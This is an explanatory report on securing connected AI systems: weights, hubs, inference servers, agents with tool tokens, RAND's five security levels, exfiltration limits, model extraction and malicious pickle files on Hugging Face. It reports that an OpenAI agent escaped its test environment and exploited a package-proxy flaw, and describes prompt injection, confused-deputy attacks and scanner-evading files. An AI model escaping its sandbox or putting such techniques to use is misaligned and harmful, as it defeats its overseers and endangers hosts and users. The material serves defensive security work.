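# How connected AI systems widen the attack surface: model weights, hosting platforms and links between systems

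## What an attacker can reach in a connected AI system

A commercial AI system consists of a trained model and the separate programs and services built around it, which often belong to different companies. One company trains the model, while others may store it, rent out the computers it runs on or build the product that customers use. These companies' systems must exchange files and messages for the product to work. An attacker may want the model, the data customers send to it, the expensive computers it runs on or a way into someone else's network. The attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to enter a system or take something from it, so each added service or connection enlarges it. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), much of the software around language models is new, changes quickly and runs outside hardened production environments. Its weaknesses are mostly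 familiar, such as a server that requires no password or a configuration file that anyone can download.

### From the training run to outside tools

Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The weights are stored in ordinary but large files. When the Chinese laboratory Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) gave their size as 753 billion parameters (the individual numbers) and 1.51 terabytes. Z.ai lets anyone download those files, while a laboratory that sells access to its model has good reason to keep them private. Before release, the weights are kept in storage next to the training machines, and researchers, administrators and the automated jobs that save the model at intervals can all write to that storage. The machines also hold credentials,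 which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove to a system that their holder may act. A training job usually needs one credential to fetch its data and another to upload the finished model.

People often upload models to a model hub, a site for publishing and downloading models and datasets. Hugging Face runs the best-known one. Besides weights, a model's repository, or folder, on the hub can contain a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model processes; adapters, which are small sets of extra weights; and scripts that load the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats each of these as a way in for attackers, since a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour without changing the base weights, and a repository can include code that runs as soon as someone loads the model.

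According to Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations*, a member with the write role can create, rename or delete any of the organisation's repositories, whereas a contributor can change only the ones they created. Programs use tokens to act for a member. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes read tokens, write tokens and fine-grained tokens, which give access only to particular resources, such as one model. An ordinary read token gives access to every private repository its owner can read, so one left in a script exposes much more than the model the script uses. The company recommends a separate token for each use, so that the owner can cancel one without breaking the rest.

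People often do not cancel leaked credentials, and a long-lived one can keep working for months or years until someone does. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that when the company retested leaked credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets, and the figure doesn't show how many of those keys protect anything valuable, but whether a key works is fairly simple to test. The obvious remedy is a credential that expires by itself. Hugging Face offers this for automated build jobs, which can obtain a short-lived token at the start of each run, so there is no stored token to steal.

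From the hub, the model goes to a hosting platform, a service that stores or runs models for many customers. Each customer writes to their own area, but the operator's staff and control software can access every customer's area. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to working language-model systems, includes insiders at the cloud provider among the people who could alter a model or read sensitive data. Customers also depend on tenant isolation, which stops one customer from reaching another's data.

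An inference server, running on the platform or on the company's own machines, loads the model and answers requests with it. It holds the weights in memory, and every request and reply passes through it. It needs a credential for the place where the weights are stored, and the administrators who configure it can change which model it loads. Programs that send it requests normally present a key, but the key may not protect the whole server. The developers of vLLM, an open-source inference server, warn that its key covers only some of the addresses on which the server answers, and that many other sensitive ones have no authentication. Large models also need several machines working together. According to vLLM's *Security Guide*, the messages between those machines are unencrypted and, for reasons of speed, there is no check on who sent them. That is tolerable on a closed network, but a software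 flaw can open the network to attackers. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 567* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a default setting in an underlying library that made an internal service listen on all of a machine's network connections, even where the operator had specified a private address. The flaw allowed remote code execution, meaning that attackers could run their own commands on the machine.

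Users reach the inference server through an application, such as a chat window or a tool that summarises documents. The application stores their conversations and holds the key to the inference server, and often a database password. Its code comes from developers, but users write part of what the model reads. A company that uses models from several providers may put a gateway between its applications and those providers. The gateway forwards requests to all of the providers, so it holds a key to each.

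The application becomes an agent once its language model can call tools and take a series of actions towards a goal. The tools may include a mailbox, a calendar or a payment system, some of them connected through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to tools. For many tools the agent holds an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. The tools store the company's records and correspondence, and many people can write to them, including anyone who knows an email address. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text written so that a model reading it will treat it as an instruction. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber-security agencies give the example of a phishing email that persuades an email-monitoring agent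 to download malware. In their view, every component of an agent system widens its attack surface.

### Stealing, tampering and passing through

An intruder at any of these stages can do three kinds of harm, which call for different defences. One is theft, which requires only read access and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice it. Revoking the credential afterwards does not recover a stolen weights file, so the useful defences limit beforehand who can read the file and how much data can leave the network.

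Tampering requires write access and harms whoever next uses what was altered. The owner can undo it with a clean copy if someone notices. If other people download the altered item, this becomes a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software, models or data they obtain from someone else. Publishers defend against this with signatures and hashes (short fingerprints of a file), which let users check that the file they received is the one the publisher released. These checks do not detect harmful instructions in the released file itself, which matters particularly for agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites work in which one malicious entry in a shared registry of agent skills, or add-on abilities, could spread to every agent that installs skills automatically. A hash would not help there, because the file matches the one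 in the registry.

Intruders sometimes break into a machine only to get the credentials stored on it. Using access to one machine or account to reach others is called lateral movement. The owner of the first machine may lose nothing of value and so rate the break-in as minor, which is a mistake if the machine held credentials for an important system. Credentials that expire quickly and grant limited access reduce the damage, as do barriers between internal networks.

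An attacker in a single position can often tamper with data, expose information and disrupt service. *LLM in the Middle* sorts threats with STRIDE, an established scheme, and lists the malicious insider separately under tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.

### Where a boundary around one organisation fails

The traditional defence against intruders is a security perimeter, the boundary between what a system's owner controls and trusts and everything else. Companies drew it around their own network and put a firewall at the edge. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) compared this to an airport, where everyone who has passed a single checkpoint into the boarding area is trusted. They objected that an attacker who gets past the checkpoint can move about unhindered,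 and that a company with cloud services and remote staff has no single edge to guard.

This problem is especially acute in a connected AI system because the company has deliberately given outsiders access. Its inference server loads whatever file the hub returns, and its customer database carries out any request with a valid token. An intruder at the hub or at a firm that makes one of the tools can therefore use a connection the company set up and a credential it issued, and the firewall rule that admits the supplier also admits the intruder.

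A machine cut off from the internet often still has an indirect connection to it, because the machine needs software. Administrators commonly give such machines access to a package proxy, a server that fetches software packages from the internet for them. Whoever controls the proxy can pass data between the machine and the internet. Shared services of this sort provided routes in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Willison (2026) reports that the OpenAI agent responsible had broken out of its closed test environment and had found an unknown flaw in a package proxy. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the path inside the company from a shared dataset-processing service to cloud credentials and internal clusters.

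Rose and colleagues proposed an approach called zero trust, which stops granting trust based on location. The owner assumes that an attacker is already inside, checks each request for each resource, and makes the area beyond any checkpoint as small as possible. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* describes example implementations that NIST has since worked on with 24 collaborators. Zero trust does not replace the firewall, which still blocks many attacks from the internet, and Rose and colleagues expected most organisations to use both. The more serious limit for AI systems is that a company can apply zero trust only to what it controls. It can check every request that a tool vendor sends, but it cannot inspect how the vendor handles the token unless a contract allows it.

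### Five components and one new link

In an invented example, a shop uses a language model to draft replies to customers. Staff read each draft, look up the order themselves in the customer records and send the answer. The system has five components.

| Component | What it stores | Credentials it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Build machine | Training code and the finished model before upload | Write token for the hub repository |
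| Hub repository | Weights and loading script | None |
| Inference server | Weights in memory; requests and replies in passing | Read token for the hub repository |
| Support application | Customers' messages and the drafts | Key to the inference server |
| Customer records | Names, addresses, orders, refunds | None |

An intruder who gains remote code execution on the inference server controls that machine, so they can copy the weights and read the customer messages that pass through it. They can also use the read token to download the repository, but they cannot alter it. They have no login for the support application, but they can change the drafts it displays, and a careless member of staff might send one. They cannot reach the build machine or the customer records.

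To save time, the shop then gives the support application an OAuth token for the customer records, so that the model can look up orders and issue refunds without staff. This link makes the application an agent. It also lets the intruder on the inference server reach the records, even though that server runs the same software and holds the same read token as before.

When a customer writes to an AI agent, the application sends the message to an inference server. The reply may contain a request to use a tool, for instance to fetch an order. The application carries out the request with its own OAuth token and sends back the result so that the model can compose the next step. An intruder on the inference server can write the replies and read the results, and can therefore request any record the token gives access to and order refunds. The token never leaves the application, so an inventory of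 the credentials on the compromised server would not show this access.

The six agencies call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning that someone with few rights gets a more privileged program to act for them. In their scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and an attacker who compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow then modifies contracts and approves payments. How far an attacker gets in the shop depends on the application. If the token opens only the record of the customer in the current conversation, and a person has to approve each refund, the new link exposes fairly little. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only once, at start-up, because an attacker can keep using an outdated approval.

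The link also gives attackers a way to reach the model without breaking into any system. The model now reads fields that customers can fill in on their own records, such as a delivery note, and an attacker can try a prompt injection there.

Even before any agent existed, a careless choice of token would have made the break-in worse. If an administrator had reused the build machine's write token on the inference server, the intruder could have altered the loading script in the repository. If the shop then discovered the break-in and wiped and rebuilt the server, the new server would load the altered script and let the intruder back in.

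### Four questions for every case

Intrusions vary widely, but they can be compared by asking how the attacker got in, which credential gave them further access, what they took or changed, and what detected or stopped them. The answers often involve different parts of the system. The US National Security Agency and its partners note in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) that attackers often combine several methods. A company that repairs only the point of entry may therefore leave the rest of the route open.

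In the shop, the attacker got in through a flaw in the inference server, perhaps at one of the addresses that the key does not cover, and a firewall would have blocked that route. They reached the records by using the application's OAuth token, though they never possessed it. They took the weights, messages and records, and changed the refunds. Detection is the hardest of the four questions to answer. The records system's log contains only requests from the support application, under its own account, for the kind of work the shop set it up to do. The six agencies warn that such logs look legitimate and delay discovery. To catch the intruder, the shop would have to compare each lookup with the conversation open at the time.

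## Theft of model weights and RAND's five security levels

Most of what a laboratory spends on a model goes into producing its weights. Training reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million for GPT-4 and Google nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. Running such a model after training cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and can run the model without its developer's monitoring or restrictions. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, collected these estimates in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of what a laboratory would need to protect its weights from attackers of different strengths.

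The researchers, led by Sella Nevo, considered only the theft or imitation of weights that a developer wants to keep private. They left out tampering, stolen training data and models that a company has already published. The files of a leading model take up terabytes, so they are much harder to steal unnoticed than a password or a page of code.

### Attackers, routes and scores

Nevo and his colleagues interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. The rest were mostly government or industry security specialists. The team sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", from amateurs to the best-equipped states, and then listed 38 routes attackers could take to the weights. They included a route if they found a real attack that had used it. They also included a few because most of the experts who commented expected such attacks soon, or because several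 experts vouched for secret cases.

The experts then scored each route for each category of attacker, from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5 (highly feasible). A score estimates how likely a single operation using that route is to succeed against an ordinary technology company with basic protection. Success means getting closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. The team then placed each defence in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks, and adjusted these placements in further rounds with the experts.

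| Group of routes | Number | A case that RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Intruders at the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. |
| Using someone's credentials | 4 | In 2012 hackers got into Dropbox with a password that an employee had reused and that had leaked from LinkedIn. |
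| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a company that vouched for websites' identities, issued false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. |
| Going round the main defences | 3 | A thief stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records of 17.5 million people. |
| Routes specific to AI | 5 | A flaw in graphics processors, revealed in January 2024, let one program read data from another's memory, which might include weights. |
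| Reaching isolated networks or picking up signals | 3 | The security company ESET counted 17 malware frameworks in 15 years that used USB devices to reach isolated networks. |
| Physical access | 7 | Attackers posing as night cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London. |
| Supply chain | 3 | Intruders reached the customer data of the retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor. |
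| Human intelligence | 5 | Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited through her political views, spied from inside US intelligence for well over a decade. |

Few of these cases involve AI, which is part of the argument, since most of the routes would be familiar to any security team. A laboratory that has closed eight of the nine groups of routes can still lose its weights through the ninth. According to the scores, eight individual routes are probably beyond the three weaker categories of attacker but open to the two strongest, and a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them.

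The scores deserve some caution because most experts commented on only a minority of them, and each published figure is a rough centre of opinion, not an average. The experts tended to agree about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed about what states can do, which matters most for the upper levels. On the AI-specific routes, they agreed mainly that nobody knows what attackers can do. RAND also warned that its assessment may understate the threat, since government specialists said the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

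### What each level is meant to stop

Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is defined by the strongest attacker it should withstand and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, prompt software updates, a log of who accesses the weights |
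| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, searches for stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorists and disloyal employees | A few central copies, restricted ways of using the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs, four layers |
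| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Complete network isolation or purpose-built tamperproof devices, eight layers |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if every other layer has failed. The number of layers needed rises with the attacker's strength because stronger attackers hold more zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. One layer may survive an attacker with two zero-days but not an attacker with fifty. The top category of operation, which few companies ever face, involves roughly a thousand people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on one target with a budget of up to $1 billion.

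SL2 does not cover insiders, whom the researchers call one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. SL3 puts disloyal employees and outside criminal groups together because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap.

The claim that a company "is at SL3" could mean that it can stop the kind of attacker that defines the level, or only that it has adopted the measures RAND lists for it. Those measures are the experts' estimate of the minimum needed to stop that attacker. A company can adopt them all and still fail, because a measure may be badly implemented or the estimate may be wrong. RAND described the lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and its interviewees disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously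 hinder a top-priority operation by a major state.

### Where the laboratories stand

Most of the public evidence consists of the companies' own policies and outsiders' estimates. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit model evaluator METR, compares the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It lists weight security as one of their common components. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined a "High" security standard without saying which attackers it should stop. Anthropic was more specific about the ASL-3 safeguards it introduced in May 2025. It designed them to stop criminal groups and most insiders, and excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, so the intended protection is close to SL3.

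A newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) are more guarded in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, writing only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures of the lower levels. Neither statement is an audit, and both are consistent with companies being able to stop ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence service.

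Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defined a parallel set of levels for a different asset, the techniques and design know-how behind a model. An employee can give these away in a conversation, so restrictions on large files do little to protect them. They recommend compartmentalisation, so that few people know the whole of anything important. They add that a laboratory also needs a suitable level of weight security, partly because the weights can reveal some of these techniques.

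In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unattainable with existing products. The SL5 Task Force has since tried to make it attainable. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, one of its leaders described it as about 40 people from across the industry who wanted to give American laboratories the option of SL5 within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, data-centre operators and chip suppliers.

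*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), whose first revision was published in May 2026, set out concrete requirements. Thiergart and colleagues started with the items that take longest to obtain, naming buildings, hardware and organisational skills as things a laboratory must plan years in advance. A company can rewrite its access rules in weeks, but it cannot quickly move a data centre that it built the wrong way.

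RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility that its designers say could be built with existing technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with data diodes, which let data pass in one direction only, and uses mathematical proof to check the most critical components. It also limits connectivity, restricts physical access and prevents operators from freely changing the software. The designers therefore recommend it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which excludes most of what a commercial laboratory sells.

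In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues for a national programme to reach the top level, partly because he expects AI models to increasingly help attackers with few resources, which would affect all five levels. If he is right, a criminal group may soon be able to do what only a state could do in 2024, and some defences that the RAND researchers reserved for SL4 will be needed at SL3.

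### Fewer copies and fewer people

Many of the stricter measures depend on knowing where every copy of the weights is. Training produces intermediate versions, administrators make backups, and a researcher may copy a model to another server temporarily and forget to delete it. An attacker needs only one copy and can target the least protected. At SL2 a company keeps weights on servers, not laptops, logs access and searches its network for unauthorized copies. At SL3 it stores them in a small number of centrally managed places, and staff cannot make their own copies.

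For SL3, RAND also suggested that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights and no more than 50 should be able to work with them directly on an isolated network. Each full copy, such as one for a new data centre, would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. A company can also tighten access in an emergency, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it locked down the weights of a research model.

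Researchers can do much of their work without read access to the model weights. Someone who wants to adjust a model can send inputs to a program that holds the weights and receive only the results. The security team has to check these programs carefully, since an apparently harmless function that returns one weight at a time would let a user collect all of them by calling it repeatedly. People who need to run arbitrary code could do so on a machine that releases very little data. Those who need unrestricted access would work on computers with no outside connections, in a closed room where storage devices are not allowed.

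These restrictions conflict with popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally, which requires full access to the weights and meets none of the conditions. Some interviewees insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

### Two people for every sensitive change

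An intruder who takes over one employee's laptop can do whatever that employee can do alone. Two-person approval requires a second employee for the most dangerous actions, so neither that intruder nor a disloyal employee can take them without a colleague's approval. For example, when an employee proposes a change to the code that controls access to the weights, a colleague reviews it on a separate machine, and the system accepts the change only after both have signed it.

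Many companies have this rule but also a way around it for emergencies, such as a button that forces a change through or an administrator who can edit the files directly. RAND called it critical to remove these bypasses. An attacker who controls two laptops could also propose a change from one overnight and approve it from the other. SL4 therefore adds a delay, for example at least 24 hours, so that other staff can see the change and block it. SL5 applies the same principle to physical presence, so nobody may work with the system alone.

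The reviewer is the weak part of the arrangement. A busy colleague who approves everything adds very little security, and an attacker may hide a harmful change inside a long, boring one.

### Encryption while the model runs

Encrypting the stored weights is routine from SL2 upwards. This protects them if a disk is stolen, but not while the model is running, because the processor has to compute with the decrypted values. The inference server normally keeps these in memory, within reach of an intruder or a dishonest administrator at the hosting company.

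Confidential computing closes this gap by decrypting the weights inside a protected area of the chip, which the rest of the computer cannot read. The chip generates the encryption key inside that area and never releases it. The area runs only code that reviewers have checked and signed in advance. That code runs the model and returns the answer, but it has no function for returning the weights or the key. An intruder on the surrounding server can still read or disrupt some of the traffic, but the weights are encrypted everywhere outside the protected area, so the intruder cannot use a copy of them.

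The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step for weight security. The technology was still immature in mid-2024, when the versions for graphics processors did not protect against physical attacks on the chip. A mistake in the approved code would also undo much of the benefit, so the code has to be short enough for people to check thoroughly. For SL5, the researchers wanted dedicated devices that can run or adjust a model but have no way, even in hardware, to output its weights. They knew of no such product.

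### Limits on outgoing data

A thief who has reached the weights must still transfer them out. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB). At 100 megabytes per second, the transfer takes about 2.8 hours, so an intruder could finish it overnight. At 100 kilobytes per second, it takes about 116 days.

The thief can shrink the file, however. Models often work reasonably well with their weights rounded to four bits, or half a byte, each. Many large models also use a "mixture of experts" design, in which different parts handle different inputs, so a quarter of the weights might be useful to a thief.

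| What the thief sends | Size | At 100 MB per second | At 100 kB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, one byte each | 1 TB | 2.8 hours | 116 days |
| All the weights, rounded to four bits | 500 GB | 1.4 hours | 58 days |
| A quarter of the weights, rounded to four bits | 125 GB | 21 minutes | 14 days |

For this reason RAND advised companies to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. As an example for SL4, it proposed that data equal to no more than 5% of the weights' size should leave per year. For the 1 TB model that means 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second. The limit of 100 kilobytes per second seems strict, but over a year it would let out three complete copies. That rate would be tolerable if companies reliably found intruders within weeks, but well-resourced attackers often stay undetected for years.

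An alarm that watches for one enormous transfer will miss a thief who splits the file and sends small pieces over many connections, or from many accounts, for months. A limit on the total data sent works against this without anyone having to recognise the pieces, but it must cover all connections and accounts together. At SL3, the researchers suggested that approved staff might each receive 1 gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. At that rate, one person would need 83 years to remove the 1 TB file, but all fifty accounts together could remove it in 20 months, and the 125-gigabyte version in about ten weeks. In the same passage, they suggested a total of less than 1% of the weights per year. For this model that is only 10 gigabytes for everybody, so the individual quotas would have to be considerably smaller.

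Limiting outgoing data is harder when a company sells access to a model, because the model's answers are also outgoing data. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a limit of 1.6 kilobytes per second allows about 400 tokens per second, enough for four customers who each receive 100. A commercial service would need a far looser limit or a great many separate installations, each with its own copy of the model to protect. The interviewees disagreed heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and badly hamper legitimate work. Both views seem to have some merit, since strict limits look practical for research and storage systems, where little data needs to leave, but much less so for machines that serve the public. Anthropic included limits of this sort in its ASL-3 safeguards and described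 them as preliminary.

### Leaked models

Two well-known leaks began with people who had received the weights legitimately. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model that an early customer's employee had leaked. The leaked copy was compressed but still impressed users, which supports the advice to assume that thieves will compress stolen weights by rounding them.

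RAND counted one of the Meta and Mistral leaks as a certain case of a leading model leaking irreversibly, and the other as an arguable case. Limits on either company's outgoing traffic would not have prevented the leaks, because the copies were already on other people's computers. Developers can guard against such leaks by letting partners use the model through an interface, or by delivering it in a device that runs the model but does not release it.

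In other reported break-ins at AI laboratories, intruders got less than the weights themselves. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and learned private details of its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Unauthorised use of a dangerous model is serious, but the owner can cut off access, whereas it cannot take back a copy of the weights. Few weight thefts are publicly known, but this is only mildly reassuring because few state operations ever become known.

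### Copying through the public interface

A thief may also try to learn the weights from a model's answers, which requires no break-in. This is called model extraction. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that it works for one part of a commercial model. The last step of a language model uses a table of weights to turn a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The list might have two thousand entries and the vocabulary fifty thousand, so all the scores are combinations of a much smaller set of numbers. Someone who collects enough scores can work out the length of the list and then the table itself, apart from differences that don't affect the output.

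The team recovered this final table for two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, and estimated that doing the same for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. They did not recover the layers beneath, which hold most of the weights. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to make such detailed scores harder for customers to obtain. The experts who spoke to RAND disagreed about how feasible it would be to extract a whole model, with answers ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. The defences at SL3 and SL4 include limits on the number of queries per customer and small random changes to the scores.

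Distillation is a cruder method, but so far people have used it on a much larger scale. The copier sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model imitates the original's behaviour but contains none of its weights, so the copier must already have a reasonable model and computing power. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The three companies are Anthropic's competitors, and outsiders cannot easily check its attribution.

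Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent distillation. If each of those exchanges had produced a thousand tokens, they would total about 64 gigabytes of ordinary text, which customers pay to receive. The provider instead has to detect patterns of use, such as a large group of new accounts asking similar questions in similar ways. RAND recommended analysing combined behaviour across each user's sessions and across all users at a given time, because a careful copier keeps each account's activity unremarkable.

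### Legal duties to protect weights

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security chapter applies to providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as carrying systemic risk. Providers that sign must state which attackers their protections are meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. This is close to the definition of SL3. The code lists protections for unreleased weights, such as a register of every place that stores them, encryption, and tight control over the software and people with access. Providers may choose other measures if these achieve the same goal. They must also report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of them.

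California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company with modest protections complies if it describes them accurately and keeps to them. Its duty to report incidents is narrower than the European one. Theft of the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and a thief may run the stolen model without causing any injury that can be traced to it.

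## Malicious model files on sharing hubs

An attacker needs only an account on a model hub to upload a model that harms the people who download it. Hugging Face hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). Users upload thousands more every day, too many to review by hand.

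### Why opening a model file can run code

Many model files are closer to small programs than to tables of numbers. Python, the main language of machine learning, has a module called pickle that saves an object from a program's memory to a file. A model is a complicated object with layers, settings and tables of weights, so pickle stores a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When someone loads the file, Python carries out the instructions one at a time.

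Most of the instructions do something harmless, such as creating a number or a list. Others fetch a function by name from the software on the computer and run it. A legitimate model file needs this ability, for example to call the function that reads its weights from disk. But whoever made the file chooses the function, and can choose one that runs operating-system commands. These commands run while the model is loading, before the victim uses it, and have the victim's access to files and credentials. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about this risk back to 2011.

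Pickle spread anyway because it is convenient and can save almost any Python object. PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building models, adopted it. Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains a short description of each table of weights (name, dimensions and where it starts), followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. Independent security audits have supported the claim that the format is safe.

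Kellas and colleagues measured how far Hugging Face users had moved from pickle to safetensors. At ten points over about two years, they used file extensions to identify the formats in every repository with at least 1,000 downloads a month. At the last point, in March 2025, about 44.9% of the 16,661 such repositories contained a pickle file. Repositories with only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month. Those with both pickle and safetensors files had 1.7 billion, but this overstates the danger, since many of those users probably load the safetensors copy. The sample also leaves out rarely downloaded repositories, where a new malicious upload would normally start.

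Developers of the best-known language models now mostly publish safetensors files, but people who adapt and republish these models sometimes add their training settings in the older pickle format.

### What researchers have found on the hubs

*Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, by the security company JFrog, describes about 100 malicious models the company had found on Hugging Face by 2024. Most were PyTorch models. One opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that gives the attacker a command line on it. The address it contacted belonged to a South Korean research network. JFrog connected a decoy computer containing fake secrets to that address, but the connection ended after a day without anyone sending a command.

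JFrog suspected that researchers had made this model, and thought that most of the harmful-looking files came from researchers or bug hunters. One file only opened the calculator on a Mac. The figure of 100 is therefore good evidence that such files could get onto the hub, but not of how many criminals were using it. Hugging Face labelled suspicious pickle files as unsafe but still let people download them.

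In early 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, found two models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged, and named the technique "nullifAI". Both contained a reverse shell. Their creator compressed them in an unusual way, and the pickle data inside broke off shortly after the malicious instructions. The scanner, Picklescan, first checked whether a file was valid and reported an error if it was not. Python does not check first, so it ran the malicious instructions before reaching the broken part. ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and then improved the scanner. The models did not imitate any popular product and looked like tests of the method.

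Some later finds were more clearly criminal. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that downloaded remote access trojans, which let an attacker control a computer from a distance. In one case the trojan's operators hid their server behind a commercial network service, which made it harder to trace.

On 7 May 2026 researchers found a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows the script secretly downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and login files for other servers. The script failed silently on Mac and Linux computers.

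The fake OpenAI repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer said these numbers were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns. Nobody knows how many people ran the script. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account that were named after popular models and contained a nearly identical script. They had been uploaded 13 days earlier. Hugging Face removed the fake OpenAI repository, but anyone who had run the script on Windows still had to wipe the computer and replace every credential stored on it.

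### What scanners miss

Three studies give a rough estimate that between one in 900 and one in 8,000 models are malicious, though each could count only what its own tool detected. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one search that found 91 among some 760,000 Hugging Face models and another that found 14 among 12,793. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog study that found 400 among more than a million.

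Some scanners read the instructions in a pickle file without running them and look for functions on a blocklist. Others load the model on an isolated machine and monitor its requests to the operating system. A restricted loader opens the model on the user's own computer but blocks any function that is not on an approved list. PyTorch has had one since late 2022 and now uses it by default.

Kellas and colleagues compared these approaches on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. They also tested their own system, PickleBall, which analyzes the source code of the library that made a model to identify the functions that library's models legitimately need, then allows only those.

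| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Harmless models flagged or refused, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Watches the model load | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One approved list | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | An approved list for each library | 0 | 51 |

ModelScan missed five of its nine because they used functions not on its blocklist. ModelTracer raised an alarm when a model started a program, opened a network connection or changed a file's permissions, but it ignored models that only read or wrote files.

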